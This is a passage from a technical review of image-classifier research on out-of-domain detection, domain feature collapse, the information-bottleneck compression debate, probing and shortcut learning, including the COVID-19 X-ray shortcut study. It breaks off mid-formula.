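| Representation and detector | FPR95, adjacent | FPR95, out-of-domain | AUROC, adjacent | AUROC, out-of-domain |
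|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned ResNet, softmax | 61.8 | 38.9 | 78.3 | 87.4 |
| Fine-tuned ResNet, nearest neighbours | 64.4 | 25.8 | 76.1 | 91.1 |
| Fine-tuned ResNet, Mahalanobis | 59.9 | 16.2 | 78.4 | 94.4 |
| Fine-tuned DINOv2, nearest neighbours | 61.9 | 25.4 | 75.8 | 91.0 |
| Frozen DINOv2, nearest neighbours | 79.7 | 0.9 | 65.1 | 99.6 |

The softmax score is the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel.

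Yang and colleagues don't define FPR95, but they count a familiar input as a false positive when the detector flags it, so their figures seem to give the share of familiar inputs flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs. On this reading, the frozen DINOv2 detector flags 79.7% of familiar pictures when it catches 95% of those from the held-out classes. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) notes that studies of OOD detection cite one another while switching between this convention and the reverse without saying so. Values under the two conventions aren't directly comparable.

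The two DINOv2 rows give the clearest evidence that supervised training has a downside. They use the same network and type of detector, and differ only in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning made the network better at separating classes within a subject (adjacent FPR95 fell from 79.7% to 61.9%) but worse at recognising that a picture belonged to another subject (out-of-domain FPR95 rose from 0.9% to 25.4%).

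Strict collapse would leave 0 bits of information about the domain. Fano's inequality gives a minimum for how much was left. Suppose half of the test pictures are familiar and half are out-of-domain, so that telling them apart perfectly takes 1 bit. A detector that gets 5% of one half and 38.9% of the other half wrong has an error rate of about 22%, which requires at least 0.24 bits. By the same calculation, the Mahalanobis score on the same ResNet requires at least 0.51 bits, and the frozen DINOv2 at least 0.81.

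Some of the remaining information may be left over from pretraining, but probably not all. Yang and colleagues also trained a ResNet from scratch with supervised contrastive learning, which uses labels to give pictures of the same class similar representations. Its out-of-domain FPR95 with nearest neighbours was 32.9%, which implies at least 0.30 bits of information.

### One network, very different scores

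The results for colon tissue depend heavily on the detector. The abstract of *Domain Feature Collapse* gives an FPR95 of 53% on MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits, but in the detailed results 53.0% is the average over all eight out-of-domain collections, and the MNIST figure is 38.2%. The fine-tuned ResNet's FPR95 on three of the collections was as follows.

| Detector | Digits | Chest X-rays | Textures |
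|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 38.2% | 3.3% | 96.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 27.7% | 16.7% | 13.2% |
| ReAct | 45.7% | 41.0% | 74.2% |

ReAct caps unusually large values in the representation before computing a score from the classifier's outputs. Textures and colon tissue appear indistinguishable to the network under the softmax score, but the Mahalanobis distance separates them fairly well using the same network's features. The representation therefore contained information for separating them that the softmax score did not capture.

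Yang and colleagues cite ReAct's 41.0% on chest X-rays as evidence that the collapse also affects related domains, since both kinds of picture are medical. But the simple softmax score reached 3.3% on the same X-rays, so the 41.0% is due more to ReAct than to anything the classifier lost.

Their tests also can't show that a single domain is the cause, because they include no comparable classifier trained on varied pictures. The softmax score can also do badly for classifiers with varied training data. Li and colleagues tested 14 models with ImageNet as the familiar data and three other collections as OOD inputs. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pictures, the softmax score also accepted an average of 66.5% of OOD pictures. This figure doesn't show that varied training is worse, because it uses the reverse convention and one of the three collections was chosen to contain classes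 similar to ImageNet's.

### Filtering by domain first

If fine-tuned features are better for new classes and frozen features are better for new domains, a detector can use both. Yang and colleagues built one with two stages. The first, the domain filter, measures how far a picture lies from its nearest training pictures (50 by default) in the frozen DINOv2 representation. It flags any picture that lies farther away than 99% of the training pictures do. The second stage applies an ordinary detector to the remaining pictures, using the fine-tuned classifier's features. They preferred this to averaging the two scores because, in an average, each detector would worsen the results where the other is strong.

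With nearest neighbours as the second stage, the filter reduced the ResNet's out-of-domain FPR95 from 25.8% to 2.5% but barely changed its adjacent FPR95 (64.4% to 64.3%). The out-of-domain result improved in all five splits of every dataset. The filter helped the Mahalanobis detector less on the ResNet, reducing its FPR95 from 16.2% to 11.8%, but on the fine-tuned DINOv2 the reduction was from 18.5% to 2.9%.

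The filter depends on the training pictures being similar to one another. The rock dataset contains close-ups, landscapes and what appears to be a marble kitchen countertop, and these outliers push the threshold far out. With the usual 99% threshold, the filtered nearest-neighbour detector still had an out-of-domain FPR95 of 52.5% on rocks. Lowering the threshold to 98% reduced this to 27.9%, but a lower threshold also flags more of the familiar pictures. Even the 99% threshold flags about 1% of them before the second stage.

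DINOv2 may have an unfair advantage because its training data probably included images like many in the test collections. Yang and colleagues added the chest X-rays to check this, assuming that both X-rays and colon tissue were new to DINOv2. DINOv2 separated the two with an FPR95 of 0.1%.

Yang and colleagues regard the filter's success as strong evidence for their theory. This success shows that the frozen features contain information about the domain in a form that a nearest-neighbour detector can use. But the filter would help just as much if the fine-tuned classifier had kept the same information in a form that its detectors use badly. They acknowledge that their experiments don't measure mutual information directly or prove that it is zero.

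### Variance in a few directions

A geometric account may explain why the information is hard to use. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, studied how a fine-tuned ResNet-50 arranges its features on eight of the same datasets. The network represents each picture as 2,048 numbers, or a point in a space with 2,048 dimensions. The variance of these points has two parts:

total variance = variance between classes + variance within classes

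With C classes, the differences between the classes' average representations span at most C − 1 directions. Training shrinks the variance within each class until nearly all the remaining variance lies in those directions. In the extreme case, known as neural collapse, every picture in a class has the same representation.

The group argues that training on a single domain also makes the network less sensitive to changes in other directions, including those that would reveal a new domain, and calls this Domain-Sensitivity Collapse. Weight decay is one possible cause, because it removes responses that don't improve the predictions, as with the smile in the one-line encoder.

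To count how many directions a representation uses, they compute its effective rank:

r = exp(−Σ q_i ln q_i)

Here q_i is the share of the variance along the i-th principal direction. If five directions have equal shares, r is 5. If three directions have shares of 90%, 5% and 5%, r is about 1.5.

| Dataset | Training classes | Effective rank | Out-of-domain FPR95, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoga poses | 4 | 4.5 | 30.2% |
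| Colon tissue | 6 | 5.2 | 12.7% |
| Kidney tissue | 5 | 5.3 | 3.7% |
| Clothing | 7 | 6.2 | 6.3% |
| Satellite pictures | 7 | 8.1 | 13.7% |
| Food | 67 | 65.3 | 52.2% |
| Rubbish | 6 | 79.0 | 14.5% |
| Rocks | 5 | 307.9 | 46.5% |

On six of the eight datasets, the effective rank is close to the number of classes, as the account predicts. The exceptions are rubbish and rocks, where differences between pictures of the same class make up 77% and 90% of the total variance, compared with about 1% for colon tissue.

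However, a low effective rank didn't reliably coincide with poor detection. Kidney tissue has a rank of only 5.3 and the best FPR95 in the table, while rocks have by far the highest rank and the second-worst FPR95. The rock dataset is small and the classifier was right on only 66.5% of its test pictures, so weak features may explain the poor detection there. Even so, the effective rank of the familiar pictures is by itself a weak predictor of how well a detector will recognise another domain.

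One reason is that unfamiliar pictures can differ from familiar ones along a direction in which familiar pictures barely vary. Suppose familiar pictures have a standard deviation of 10 along a class direction and 0.1 along another, and a picture from a new domain is shifted by 1 along the second. In Euclidean distance, the shift is small compared with the usual spread between classes. The Mahalanobis distance divides by the standard deviation in each direction, so the shift counts as 10 standard deviations and is easy to detect.

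Measurements suggest that such shifts are common. Yang and colleagues calculated how much of each feature vector lay outside the main class directions. In 38 of the 40 classifiers with ordinary training, this part was larger on average for OOD inputs than for familiar ones, so the networks still responded to the difference. This is consistent with the detectors' ranking on the eight datasets, where the average out-of-domain FPR95 was 25.6% for the Mahalanobis distance, 35.0% for nearest neighbours and 51.3% for the softmax score.

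Their theoretical result on why distances fail assumes that both familiar and OOD inputs have very little outside the class directions. In that case even the Mahalanobis distance may not help, because detectors often add a constant to every variance to keep the calculation stable. If the constant in the example above is 1, the shift of 10 standard deviations shrinks to about 1. The group presents the result as a way to diagnose failure when the assumption holds, and does not say that every possible detector must fail.

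### Keeping the domain with a teacher

If training discards domain features because the task doesn't need them, another approach is to change the task. Yang and colleagues propose Teacher-Guided Training, which uses a frozen DINOv2 as a teacher for the new classifier. For each training picture, they take the teacher's features and remove the directions that separate the average features of the classes. What remains is the residual, u, which reflects things like style, texture and how the picture was taken. During training, a small extra network, h, has to predict u from the classifier's representation z. The loss is

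L = classification loss + λ · (1 − cos(h(z), u))

The cosine is 1 when the prediction points in the same direction as the residual. The main experiments use λ = 1. The teacher and h are discarded after training, so the finished classifier needs no more computation than an ordinary one.

The table gives the average FPR95 for the ResNet-50 over the eight datasets, in per cent.

| Detector | Out-of-domain, ordinary | Out-of-domain, with teacher | Adjacent, ordinary | Adjacent, with teacher |
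|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 51.31 | 42.18 | 73.01 | 66.72 |
| Nearest neighbours | 34.98 | 22.71 | 70.28 | 68.39 |
| Mahalanobis | 25.55 | 13.94 | 70.12 | 59.07 |

Here the paper states its FPR95 convention, which the 2025 figures also seem to follow. The ordinary classifier looks worse than in the 2025 tests partly because the eight datasets include the rocks but not butterflies, playing cards or leaves.

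The size of the improvement is somewhat uncertain because the paper's results are inconsistent. The text gives 20.06% for nearest neighbours with the teacher, but the table gives 22.71%, which matches the average of the results for the individual datasets. For the Mahalanobis distance, the individual results average 22.5% without the teacher and 15.6% with it, so the improvement may be closer to 7 percentage points than to the 11.6 implied by the table.

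The improvement was also uneven. The paper describes the reduction in FPR95 as proportional to the increase in effective rank, based on five of the datasets. On the yoga pose dataset, which was not one of the five, effective rank rose from 4.5 to 47.0, but out-of-domain FPR95 with the Mahalanobis distance went from 30.2% to 31.7%. On clothing, the rank roughly tripled and the Mahalanobis detector improved, but the softmax score's FPR95 rose from 19.7% to 53.7%. In a separate test on satellite pictures, the best value of λ depended on the detector.

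Better domain features may be only part of the reason the method works. The teacher also improved detection of held-out classes, which come from the same domain as the training pictures. Classification accuracy rose from 66.5% to 74.2% on rocks and from 52.9% to 57.8% on food, although it fell from 84.8% to 80.7% on yoga poses. DINOv2 learned from far more pictures than these datasets contain, so it may have taught the ResNet better features in general. Comparing the method with a student that copies all of the teacher's features, including the class directions, would help separate the two explanations, but the experiments don't include one.

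When the student was also a pretrained DINOv2, the benefit depended on the detector. The softmax score's out-of-domain FPR95 fell from 52.47% to 44.41%, nearly as large a drop as on the ResNet. Distance-based detectors improved much less, from 31.87% to 29.99% for nearest neighbours and from 22.30% to 21.46% for the Mahalanobis distance. Yang and colleagues suggest that the gains were smaller overall because a student that starts with the same weights as its teacher has less to learn from it. But fine-tuning had made this student much worse at out-of-domain detection than the frozen teacher, whose FPR95 was 1.09%. If the extra loss reliably preserved domain features, it should have prevented more of that damage.

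The frozen teacher had the opposite weakness, with an adjacent FPR95 of 81.21%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to features that contain no information about the classes, but their colon tissue result suggests otherwise. The teacher's AUROC on held-out tissue types was 28.6%, so it usually ranked new types as more familiar than known ones. Reversing the score would give 71.4%, which would be impossible if the features contained no relevant information. A nearest-neighbour detector on frozen DINOv2 features reached 73.0% on the same dataset in the 2025 tests.

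### New classes that resemble a known one

A classifier can also fail to represent differences within its own domain if those differences never helped to separate its training classes. For example, the classifier that Li and colleagues trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. Its training classes came from varied scenes, so this wasn't a case of single-domain training. They also found that a small network that distinguished cars from trucks classified many dogs as trucks, about as confidently as it did real trucks.

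Their linear classifier, trained on features from both ID and OOD inputs, could also help settle how much domain information fine-tuned classifiers lose. If it does much better than an ordinary detector, the features contain the information but the detector uses it poorly. Applying this test to the classifiers trained on tissue or satellite images would show directly how easily a linear classifier can separate the domains. Neither of the two papers on domain collapse includes it.

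On ImageNet, Li and colleagues found that larger models had more useful features. But even with the largest DINOv2, the linear classifier's AUROC on similar new classes was below 95%, and the best ordinary detector did worse.

Adding examples of OOD inputs to the training data makes the classifier more likely to keep features that distinguish them. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with a third class for anything else, using cups and skyscrapers as its examples. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the third class, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

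They also tried outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to give every class the same probability for OOD examples. This improved detection on most of their test collections, though not on handwritten digits. It also lowered the classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on altered or unusual pictures of the classes it was meant to recognise.

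## Do networks discard what their task does not need?

The theorems about label blindness and domain feature collapse assume a minimal representation, which keeps only what the training task needs. Ordinary training doesn't explicitly aim for one. In experiments, trained networks usually weaken unneeded information without removing it, and they sometimes learn features that have nothing to do with the label. The closest case to real blindness occurs in contrastive learning, when learning an easy feature keeps the network from learning a harder one.

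### The dispute over compression

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, argued that networks compress by themselves. They trained small networks with up to seven layers to predict a label with about 1 bit of information from 12-bit inputs. During training, they estimated each layer's information about the input, I(x;z), and about the label, I(z;y1), by dividing each neuron's output range into 30 equal bins and treating outputs in the same bin as identical.

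Both quantities rose in a short first phase, then I(x;z) fell in a much longer second phase. They attributed the fall to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights using a small random batch of examples at a time, and believed that the fall largely explains why deep networks don't overfit. If they were right in general, long training would bring any network close to the minimality that the theorems assume.

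Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reproduced the result in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2018) and showed that it depended on the activation function, which turns a neuron's weighted input into its output. The original networks used tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1. ReLU, a more common choice, outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. With ReLU, I(x;z) rose throughout training.

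A single neuron z = tanh(w·x), where x follows a normal distribution, shows why. When w is small, the outputs are near zero and fall into a few bins. A larger w spreads them over more bins, so the estimate of I(x;z) rises. When w is very large, almost every output is close to −1 or 1, and the estimate drops to about 1 bit. A tanh network that starts with small weights and ends with large ones therefore seems to gain information and then lose it. ReLU has no upper limit, so its positive outputs keep spreading out as w grows.

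Saxe and colleagues also found compression in tanh networks trained on the whole dataset at every step, without random batches. Some networks compressed and still overfitted, while others performed well on new data without compressing.

### What the bins measured

*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) points out that a tanh network without added noise almost never gives two different inputs exactly the same output. With finitely many possible inputs, I(x;z) therefore equals H(x) whatever the weights are, and with continuous inputs it is infinite. In the experiment with 12-bit inputs, the true value was 12 bits throughout training. The binned estimate fell because it measured clustering. Training moved the outputs for inputs of the same class closer together, so more of them shared a bin.

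Taken literally, this means such networks cannot satisfy the theorems' premise. Suppose a tanh network learns to classify the expressions in 28,709 different photographs. Its representation has 14.8 bits of information about which photograph it received, while a label with seven values needs at most 2.8. With 12 excess bits, the bound on I(x2;z) rules out almost nothing. ReLU networks can lose mutual information, because all negative inputs to a neuron give zero. Clustering still matters in practice, since anything that reads the representation has limited precision, but it affects usable information rather than mutual information.

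Goldfeld and colleagues made I(x;z) meaningful by adding random noise to every neuron, both in training and in use. On handwritten digits, a network made about 50 errors without noise and 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, but about 2,200 when the standard deviation was 0.5. In these noisy networks, I(x;z) sometimes fell during training, and it always followed the degree of clustering.

Later experiments give conflicting results on when a compression phase occurs. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that ReLU networks compressed in some runs and not in others. *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found no such phase in standard image networks, even with tanh. In *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023), a noisy classifier had no clear large-scale compression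 phase, and the number of smaller phases seemed to vary between layers. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) reports clear phases where the standard measure shows none, but it redefines the bottleneck in terms of information that inputs provide only in combination.

*Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) attributes the inconsistent findings to the difficulty of estimating mutual information. The general idea is still used, for instance in *Learning is Forgetting* (2026), which treats language model training as lossy compression. But the claim that all deep networks pass through a compression phase is no longer generally accepted.

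Label blindness doesn't depend on a compression phase, because it concerns I(x2;z), not the total I(x;z). Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network on 100 inputs, only 30 of which affected the correct answer. To get finite values, they calculated information as if the hidden layer contained added noise. Information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, although the total showed no compression. A network can therefore lose information about an irrelevant feature while its total information grows.

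### Losses from the architecture and from training

In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measured information loss without estimating mutual information. For nine image networks trained on ImageNet, they tried to reconstruct small patches of each layer's input from that layer's output with a linear decoder. Their score, R², is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. Excluding layers whose filters cover a single position, the first layer scored about 1.0 and the last scored 0.1 to 0.4 in seven of the networks.

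Most of this loss came from the architecture. Layers lost nearly as much when their trained weights were replaced with random ones. This comparison covered 13 trained networks, including four trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The average difference between trained and random weights ranged from −0.103 to +0.039, and trained weights did worse in ten of the networks. The best predictor of loss was the number of directions in which a layer's input varied, relative to the layer's number of outputs.

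However, the random weights replaced only the layer under test, so its input still came from trained layers that might already have removed information. A comparison of two datasets suggests that trained layers do this. The last layer of the VGG16 network scored 0.98 after training on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 0.75 after training on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Averaged over all layers, the gap between the datasets was the same with random weights, so it came from the layers' inputs. The earlier layers probably passed on less variation when they had fewer classes to separate, which fits the low effective rank of many classifiers trained on narrow datasets. A layer can therefore score high because its input has little variation left to lose.

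### What a probe can show

A probe may fail because it is too weak, even when the representation contains the information. Spiridonov and colleagues describe a disagreement about how to choose a probe. Some researchers prefer simple probes, so that a success can be attributed to the representation rather than the probe. Others want the most powerful probe available, because a weak one underestimates how much information the representation contains.

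Spiridonov and colleagues tried decoders of several sizes. In layers with a real bottleneck, larger decoders kept recovering more, so the researchers treat their scores as lower bounds. The comparison between trained and random weights depended less on decoder size. In 18 of 20 cases, the same set of weights did better with both the smallest and the largest decoder.

Two controls make a probe's score easier to interpret. One is to train the same probe on shuffled labels, which shows how well it can score when the labels are unrelated to the input. The other is to probe an untrained network. Random weights preserve much of the information in the input, so a feature that a probe can read after training may not be a result of the training.

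A probe's result also depends on the examples used to fit it. If the background predicts the bird in those examples, the probe can score well on similar examples by using the background alone. A probe also provides little evidence about label values missing from its examples, so success with six expressions doesn't show that the representation distinguishes a seventh.

### Irrelevant features fade but remain readable

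Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, created almost the situation that the label blindness theorem describes. They generated pictures of simple objects with ten possible shapes, ten textures and ten colours. Each training set contained 3,430 pictures that used seven values of each feature, and the three features were unrelated. They trained two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to name one of the features, then froze the networks and fitted linear probes for all three.

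Probes could identify all three features before any training, and they identified colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer. A second set of pictures showed large letters made up of small copies of another letter. From the same layer of an untrained AlexNet, probes identified the large letter and the small letter each more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing.

Training made the feature that the task needed easier for probes to identify, unless they could already identify it perfectly. The other features became harder to identify than in the untrained network, but probes still did better than chance. So even when a feature is independent of the task, these networks only partly remove it.

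A feature can also become harder to read during training even when it is useful for the task. Hermann and Lampinen made shape and colour match perfectly, so that a network could use either one. In the trained AlexNet, colour was almost perfectly readable, but in two of the layers they probed, shape was harder to read than before training. When shape and texture matched, the network favoured shape. In both cases it favoured the feature that was easier to read before training.

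Networks came closer to blindness when a feature was hard to compute. In one experiment, each input was a string of 32 bits. The first 16 bits contained an easy feature that a single linear layer could extract, and the other 16 contained a difficult one that required an XOR. When the network relied on the easy feature, linear probes could not reliably decode the difficult one, and nonlinear probes did little better. However, probes could still decode individual input bits with about 80% accuracy.

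Small errors in the bits may explain the difference. If each bit is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, the XOR of two bits is right 68% of the time, and the XOR of four bits only 56%. A representation can therefore keep a fairly good copy of every part of an input and still lose most of the information about a label that depends on several parts together.

### Reading the signal with a new last layer

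Last-layer retraining uses a probe to repair a network. In deep feature reweighting, the version Kirichenko and colleagues used, developers freeze a trained network and fit a new linear output layer to examples in which every combination of label and nuisance is equally common. This can work only if the representation already contains the signal, so a large improvement is evidence against blindness.

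Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, studied why retraining the output layer works, using two image and two text datasets. They found a drastic improvement when the examples used to fit the new layer were better balanced than the original training data, but none when they were equally unbalanced. Earlier research had suggested that the method helps even in the second case. The balanced examples evidently changed how much weight the output layer gave to features the network had already learned.

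They had expected neural collapse, which, if complete, would erase every difference within a class, including the difference between a water bird on land and one on water. But it did not seem to occur within the usual length of training on any of the four datasets. The colon tissue classifiers came much closer, so how far a network compresses seems to depend on the data and the training.

Hill and colleagues tested only networks that had been pretrained on large collections of pictures or text, and some of the surviving signal may have come from that pretraining. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* applied last-layer retraining to medical data and found that it can improve accuracy for the worst group, but that the resulting classifier is still susceptible to spurious correlations.

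### Learning features that don't help

Training can also add information that the task doesn't need. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, analysed a model in which each input combines core features, which determine the label, with background features that are independent of it:

x = Σ_core y z_j m_j + Σ_background z_j m_j

Here the label y is 1 or −1, each feature has a direction m_j at right angles to the others, and z_j is a random strength between 0 and 1. An ideal classifier would ignore the background features, but Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network trained by stochastic gradient descent learns them, even with weight decay.

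This happens because inputs that leave a ReLU neuron inactive don't change its weights, and during training many neurons become active almost exclusively for one class. Each input that activates such a neuron pushes its weight on a background feature up in proportion to z_j if the input comes from the neuron's own class, and down if it comes from the other class. Suppose the classes are equally common and z_j averages 0.5. If the neuron is active only for its own class, that class contributes ½ × 0.5 = 0.25 and the other contributes nothing, so the weight grows. A linear neuron is active for both classes, so the contributions cancel (0.25 − 0.25 = 0). Zhang and colleagues proved that linear networks avoid the problem.

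The contaminated network is almost perfectly accurate on inputs that resemble its training data. But if the background strengths become negative on new data, they reduce the activity of neurons that also respond to the core features, and the network makes errors. The background never predicted the label, so these errors don't come from a shortcut. In this model, a network that discarded the irrelevant information would do better on the new data.

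The evidence from deep networks is less direct. Zhang and colleagues added red pixels, unrelated to the class, to CIFAR-10 pictures, and visualisations of the trained network's features showed a clear change in colour. They also trained new networks to copy the representations of CLIP and other large pretrained models. The copies did about as well as the originals on familiar data, but on shifted versions of ImageNet they closed only about half of the robustness gap between ordinary networks and the originals. Contamination may explain the remaining gap, but another possible reason is that a copy can match the original on its training data and still differ from it on other data.

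### When an easy feature crowds out a harder one

In contrastive learning, any feature that both altered copies of a picture share can help the encoder match them. Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, built datasets with competing shared features. They found that a few bits of an easy feature could suppress or completely prevent the learning of other features.

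One of these datasets, MNIST RandBit, adds a channel of random bits to pictures of handwritten digits. With 15 bits there are 32,768 possible values, so in a batch of 256 pictures, a given picture has less than a 1% chance of sharing its value with another. An encoder can therefore use the bits to match nearly every pair of copies without representing the digit. The SimCLR network that seemed to ignore mouths and eyebrows may have matched faces in a similar way.

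*Learning the Unlearned* (2024) tests contrastive learning on pictures that combine a CIFAR photograph with an MNIST digit. After training with SimCLR, a linear classifier identified the photograph's class with 10% accuracy, the same as guessing among ten classes. With MoCo-v2, another contrastive method, accuracy was 77%. Depending on the method, the same kind of data can thus produce a representation that looks blind to a linear probe or one that clearly isn't. A more powerful probe might still find some information about the photograph's class in the SimCLR representation.

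*Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) proves that, for any feature, an encoder can reach the lowest possible training loss whether it suppresses the feature or distinguishes its values, so the loss alone doesn't determine which kind of encoder results. In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) attribute suppression to gradient descent's bias towards simple solutions. They studied linear encoders and defined the simplest as the one with the smallest sum of squared weights (the minimum norm).

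Xue and colleagues proved that when the representation has too few dimensions for all the features, the minimum-norm encoder keeps those that vary most between pictures. If the class feature isn't among them, the encoder ignores it completely, although another encoder with the same loss would keep it. More dimensions should therefore help. They tested this with networks of different widths on pictures from CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes belong to 20 broader groups, after adding one random bit to each picture.

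| Network width | Accuracy on 100 classes | Accuracy on 20 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11.67% | 23.53% |
| 64 | 34.11% | 52.32% |
| 128 | 38.51% | 57.40% |

Even the narrowest network scored well above chance, which is 1% for classes and 5% for groups. Wider networks are also more capable in general, so their higher accuracy isn't due only to less suppression.

Extra dimensions don't always help. Xue and colleagues proved that the minimum-norm encoder can omit the class feature from a representation of any size. This happens if the pictures contain many irrelevant features and the alterations disturb the class feature but not the irrelevant ones. In their tests with 15 random bits, larger representations did not solve the problem. The remedy is to alter the copies in ways that disrupt the easy feature, such as distorting colours when the background colour reveals which copies match.

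Their result for contrastive learning with labels is even closer to the label blindness theorem. Suppose the task is to give similar representations to animals of the same species, cat or dog, and half of each species is fluffy. Every encoder with the lowest loss gives all the training pictures of dogs the same representation. On new pictures, some of these encoders still produce representations from which one can tell almost perfectly whether a dog is fluffy. But the minimum-norm encoder's representations contain no information about fluffiness, which is strict label blindness. This results from a preference for small weights, without explicitly minimising I(x;z).

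Real networks lose such differences only in part. Xue and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the labels of the 20 groups in CIFAR-100, then tested how well a linear classifier could identify the 100 classes from the network's features. Accuracy rose for about 200 passes through the training data and then fell. This resembles the two phases that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby described, but the measurement doesn't depend on sorting activations into bins.

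The final accuracy was 26.11%. Each group has five classes, so a representation that perfectly identified the group but held no other information would allow 20% accuracy. The network had therefore kept some information about the classes within each group, though perhaps not much. When Xue and colleagues added a loss term that required the encoder to match copies of individual pictures, accuracy rose to 41.37%.

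## Why do networks use a shortcut when the true signal is available?

A network relies on a shortcut if changing the nuisance changes its answers. It can rely on a shortcut without being blind to the signal, as the Waterbirds network did. Most studies of shortcuts measure only reliance, because researchers can detect it from a network's answers alone, whereas detecting blindness requires examining the representation.

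### Rules that pass the usual test

Many decision rules fit the training data, and some of those also work on new data from the same distribution. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) calls such a rule a shortcut if it fails on data from a different distribution, where the intended rule still works.

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small, fully connected network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons in the other two corners. At least three rules fit these pictures, based on the object's shape, its size (the moons had fewer white pixels) or its position. The network learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer indicated the object. Position is easy for such a network because a weighted sum of pixels can compare the brightness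 of the corners, while recognising a shape takes more computation. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network's design would have prevented this shortcut.

Training a classifier rewards any feature that separates the classes in the data, whether or not it defines them. For example, standard image networks rely so much on texture that they label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Shortcut learning is defined only by a network's answers, so the result with the stars and moons shows that the network relied on position, though its hidden layers may still have contained information about shape.

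### Recognising the source of an X-ray

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) trained networks in the same way and tested them on X-rays from other hospitals.

Positive images were scarce, so the earlier groups had combined separate collections. DeGrave and colleagues did the same in their first dataset, which combined 112,120 negative X-rays from one hospital in the United States with positive ones from a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific publications and websites. In their second dataset, the 96,270 negative and 1,596 positive images came from two collections in the same region of Spain. They then tested each network on the dataset it had not trained on. They report these AUROCs for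 telling positive images from negative ones.

| Training data | New images from the same sources | Images from the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| US hospital and publications | 99.2% | 76% |
| Two Spanish collections | 99.5% | 70% |

Guessing gives 50%, so the first network lost about half of its advantage over guessing, and the second lost more than half.

The cause was collecting images one label at a time. Taking positive images from one place and negative images from another filters by both label and source, like the earlier example with q at or near zero. In the Spanish data, the source completely determined the label, so any visible difference between the two collections predicted the disease. For instance, the X-ray beam passed from front to back in 58% of the positive images and less than 5% of the negative ones.

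A 2021 article from the Allen School, the department where the three worked, quotes Janizek as saying that methods for reducing milder associations don't work when the association is perfect. Some of those methods try to remove information about the source from the representation. In these data, removing all information about the source would also remove all information about the disease.

To find out what the networks used, DeGrave and colleagues edited individual X-rays. Radiographers place a small marker on each image to show left or right, and its style differed between the collections. Giving a negative image the marker from a positive one raised the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about 50%. The reverse swap lowered the estimate for the positive image only from 99.995% to 98.8%, so the network also used other features. Both changes were significantly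 larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of an image, where they usually appeared in positive images, also raised the estimate.

The group tested other explanations for why the networks did poorly elsewhere. Simpler models had the same problem, and so did networks tested with stricter labels, under which an X-ray counted as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease in it.

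However, the networks may also have represented the disease. The group trained other networks to alter negative X-rays until they resembled positive ones. These networks changed the markers and the image borders, but they also made the lungs more opaque, as COVID-19 does. The signal was therefore learnable from the images. Some shortcuts work in both datasets, so the classifier's AUROC of 76% in other hospitals does not confirm that it had learned this signal. For example, networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in either dataset, and both may be correlated with the disease. The study shows that the networks relied on shortcuts, but not how much information about the lungs their representation contained. Fitting a new output layer to images in which source and disease are unrelated would help to settle this.

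*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looks for shortcuts in the data before anyone trains a diagnostic network. Each "detective" is a classifier that responds to a single property, such as sharpness or contrast. If the classifier can separate positive from negative images, that property is a possible shortcut. Sharpness and contrast were both possible shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset made by computer scientists, but neither was in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The method can't show whether a particular network uses a shortcut, and it misses any property that has no detective.

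DeGrave thought that clinical use of the COVID-19 models was "rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors usually diagnose the disease with a laboratory test.

### Why a perfect signal can lose to an imperfect shortcut

In the COVID-19 data, a network could fit the labels almost perfectly by recognising the source, so learning signs of the disease would have reduced its training loss very little. But networks also rely on shortcuts that are less accurate than the signal. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, studied a task in which the signal alone predicts the label perfectly and the shortcut is right only 90% of the time.

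Each input is a list of 300 numbers:

x = [B·n, y, δ]

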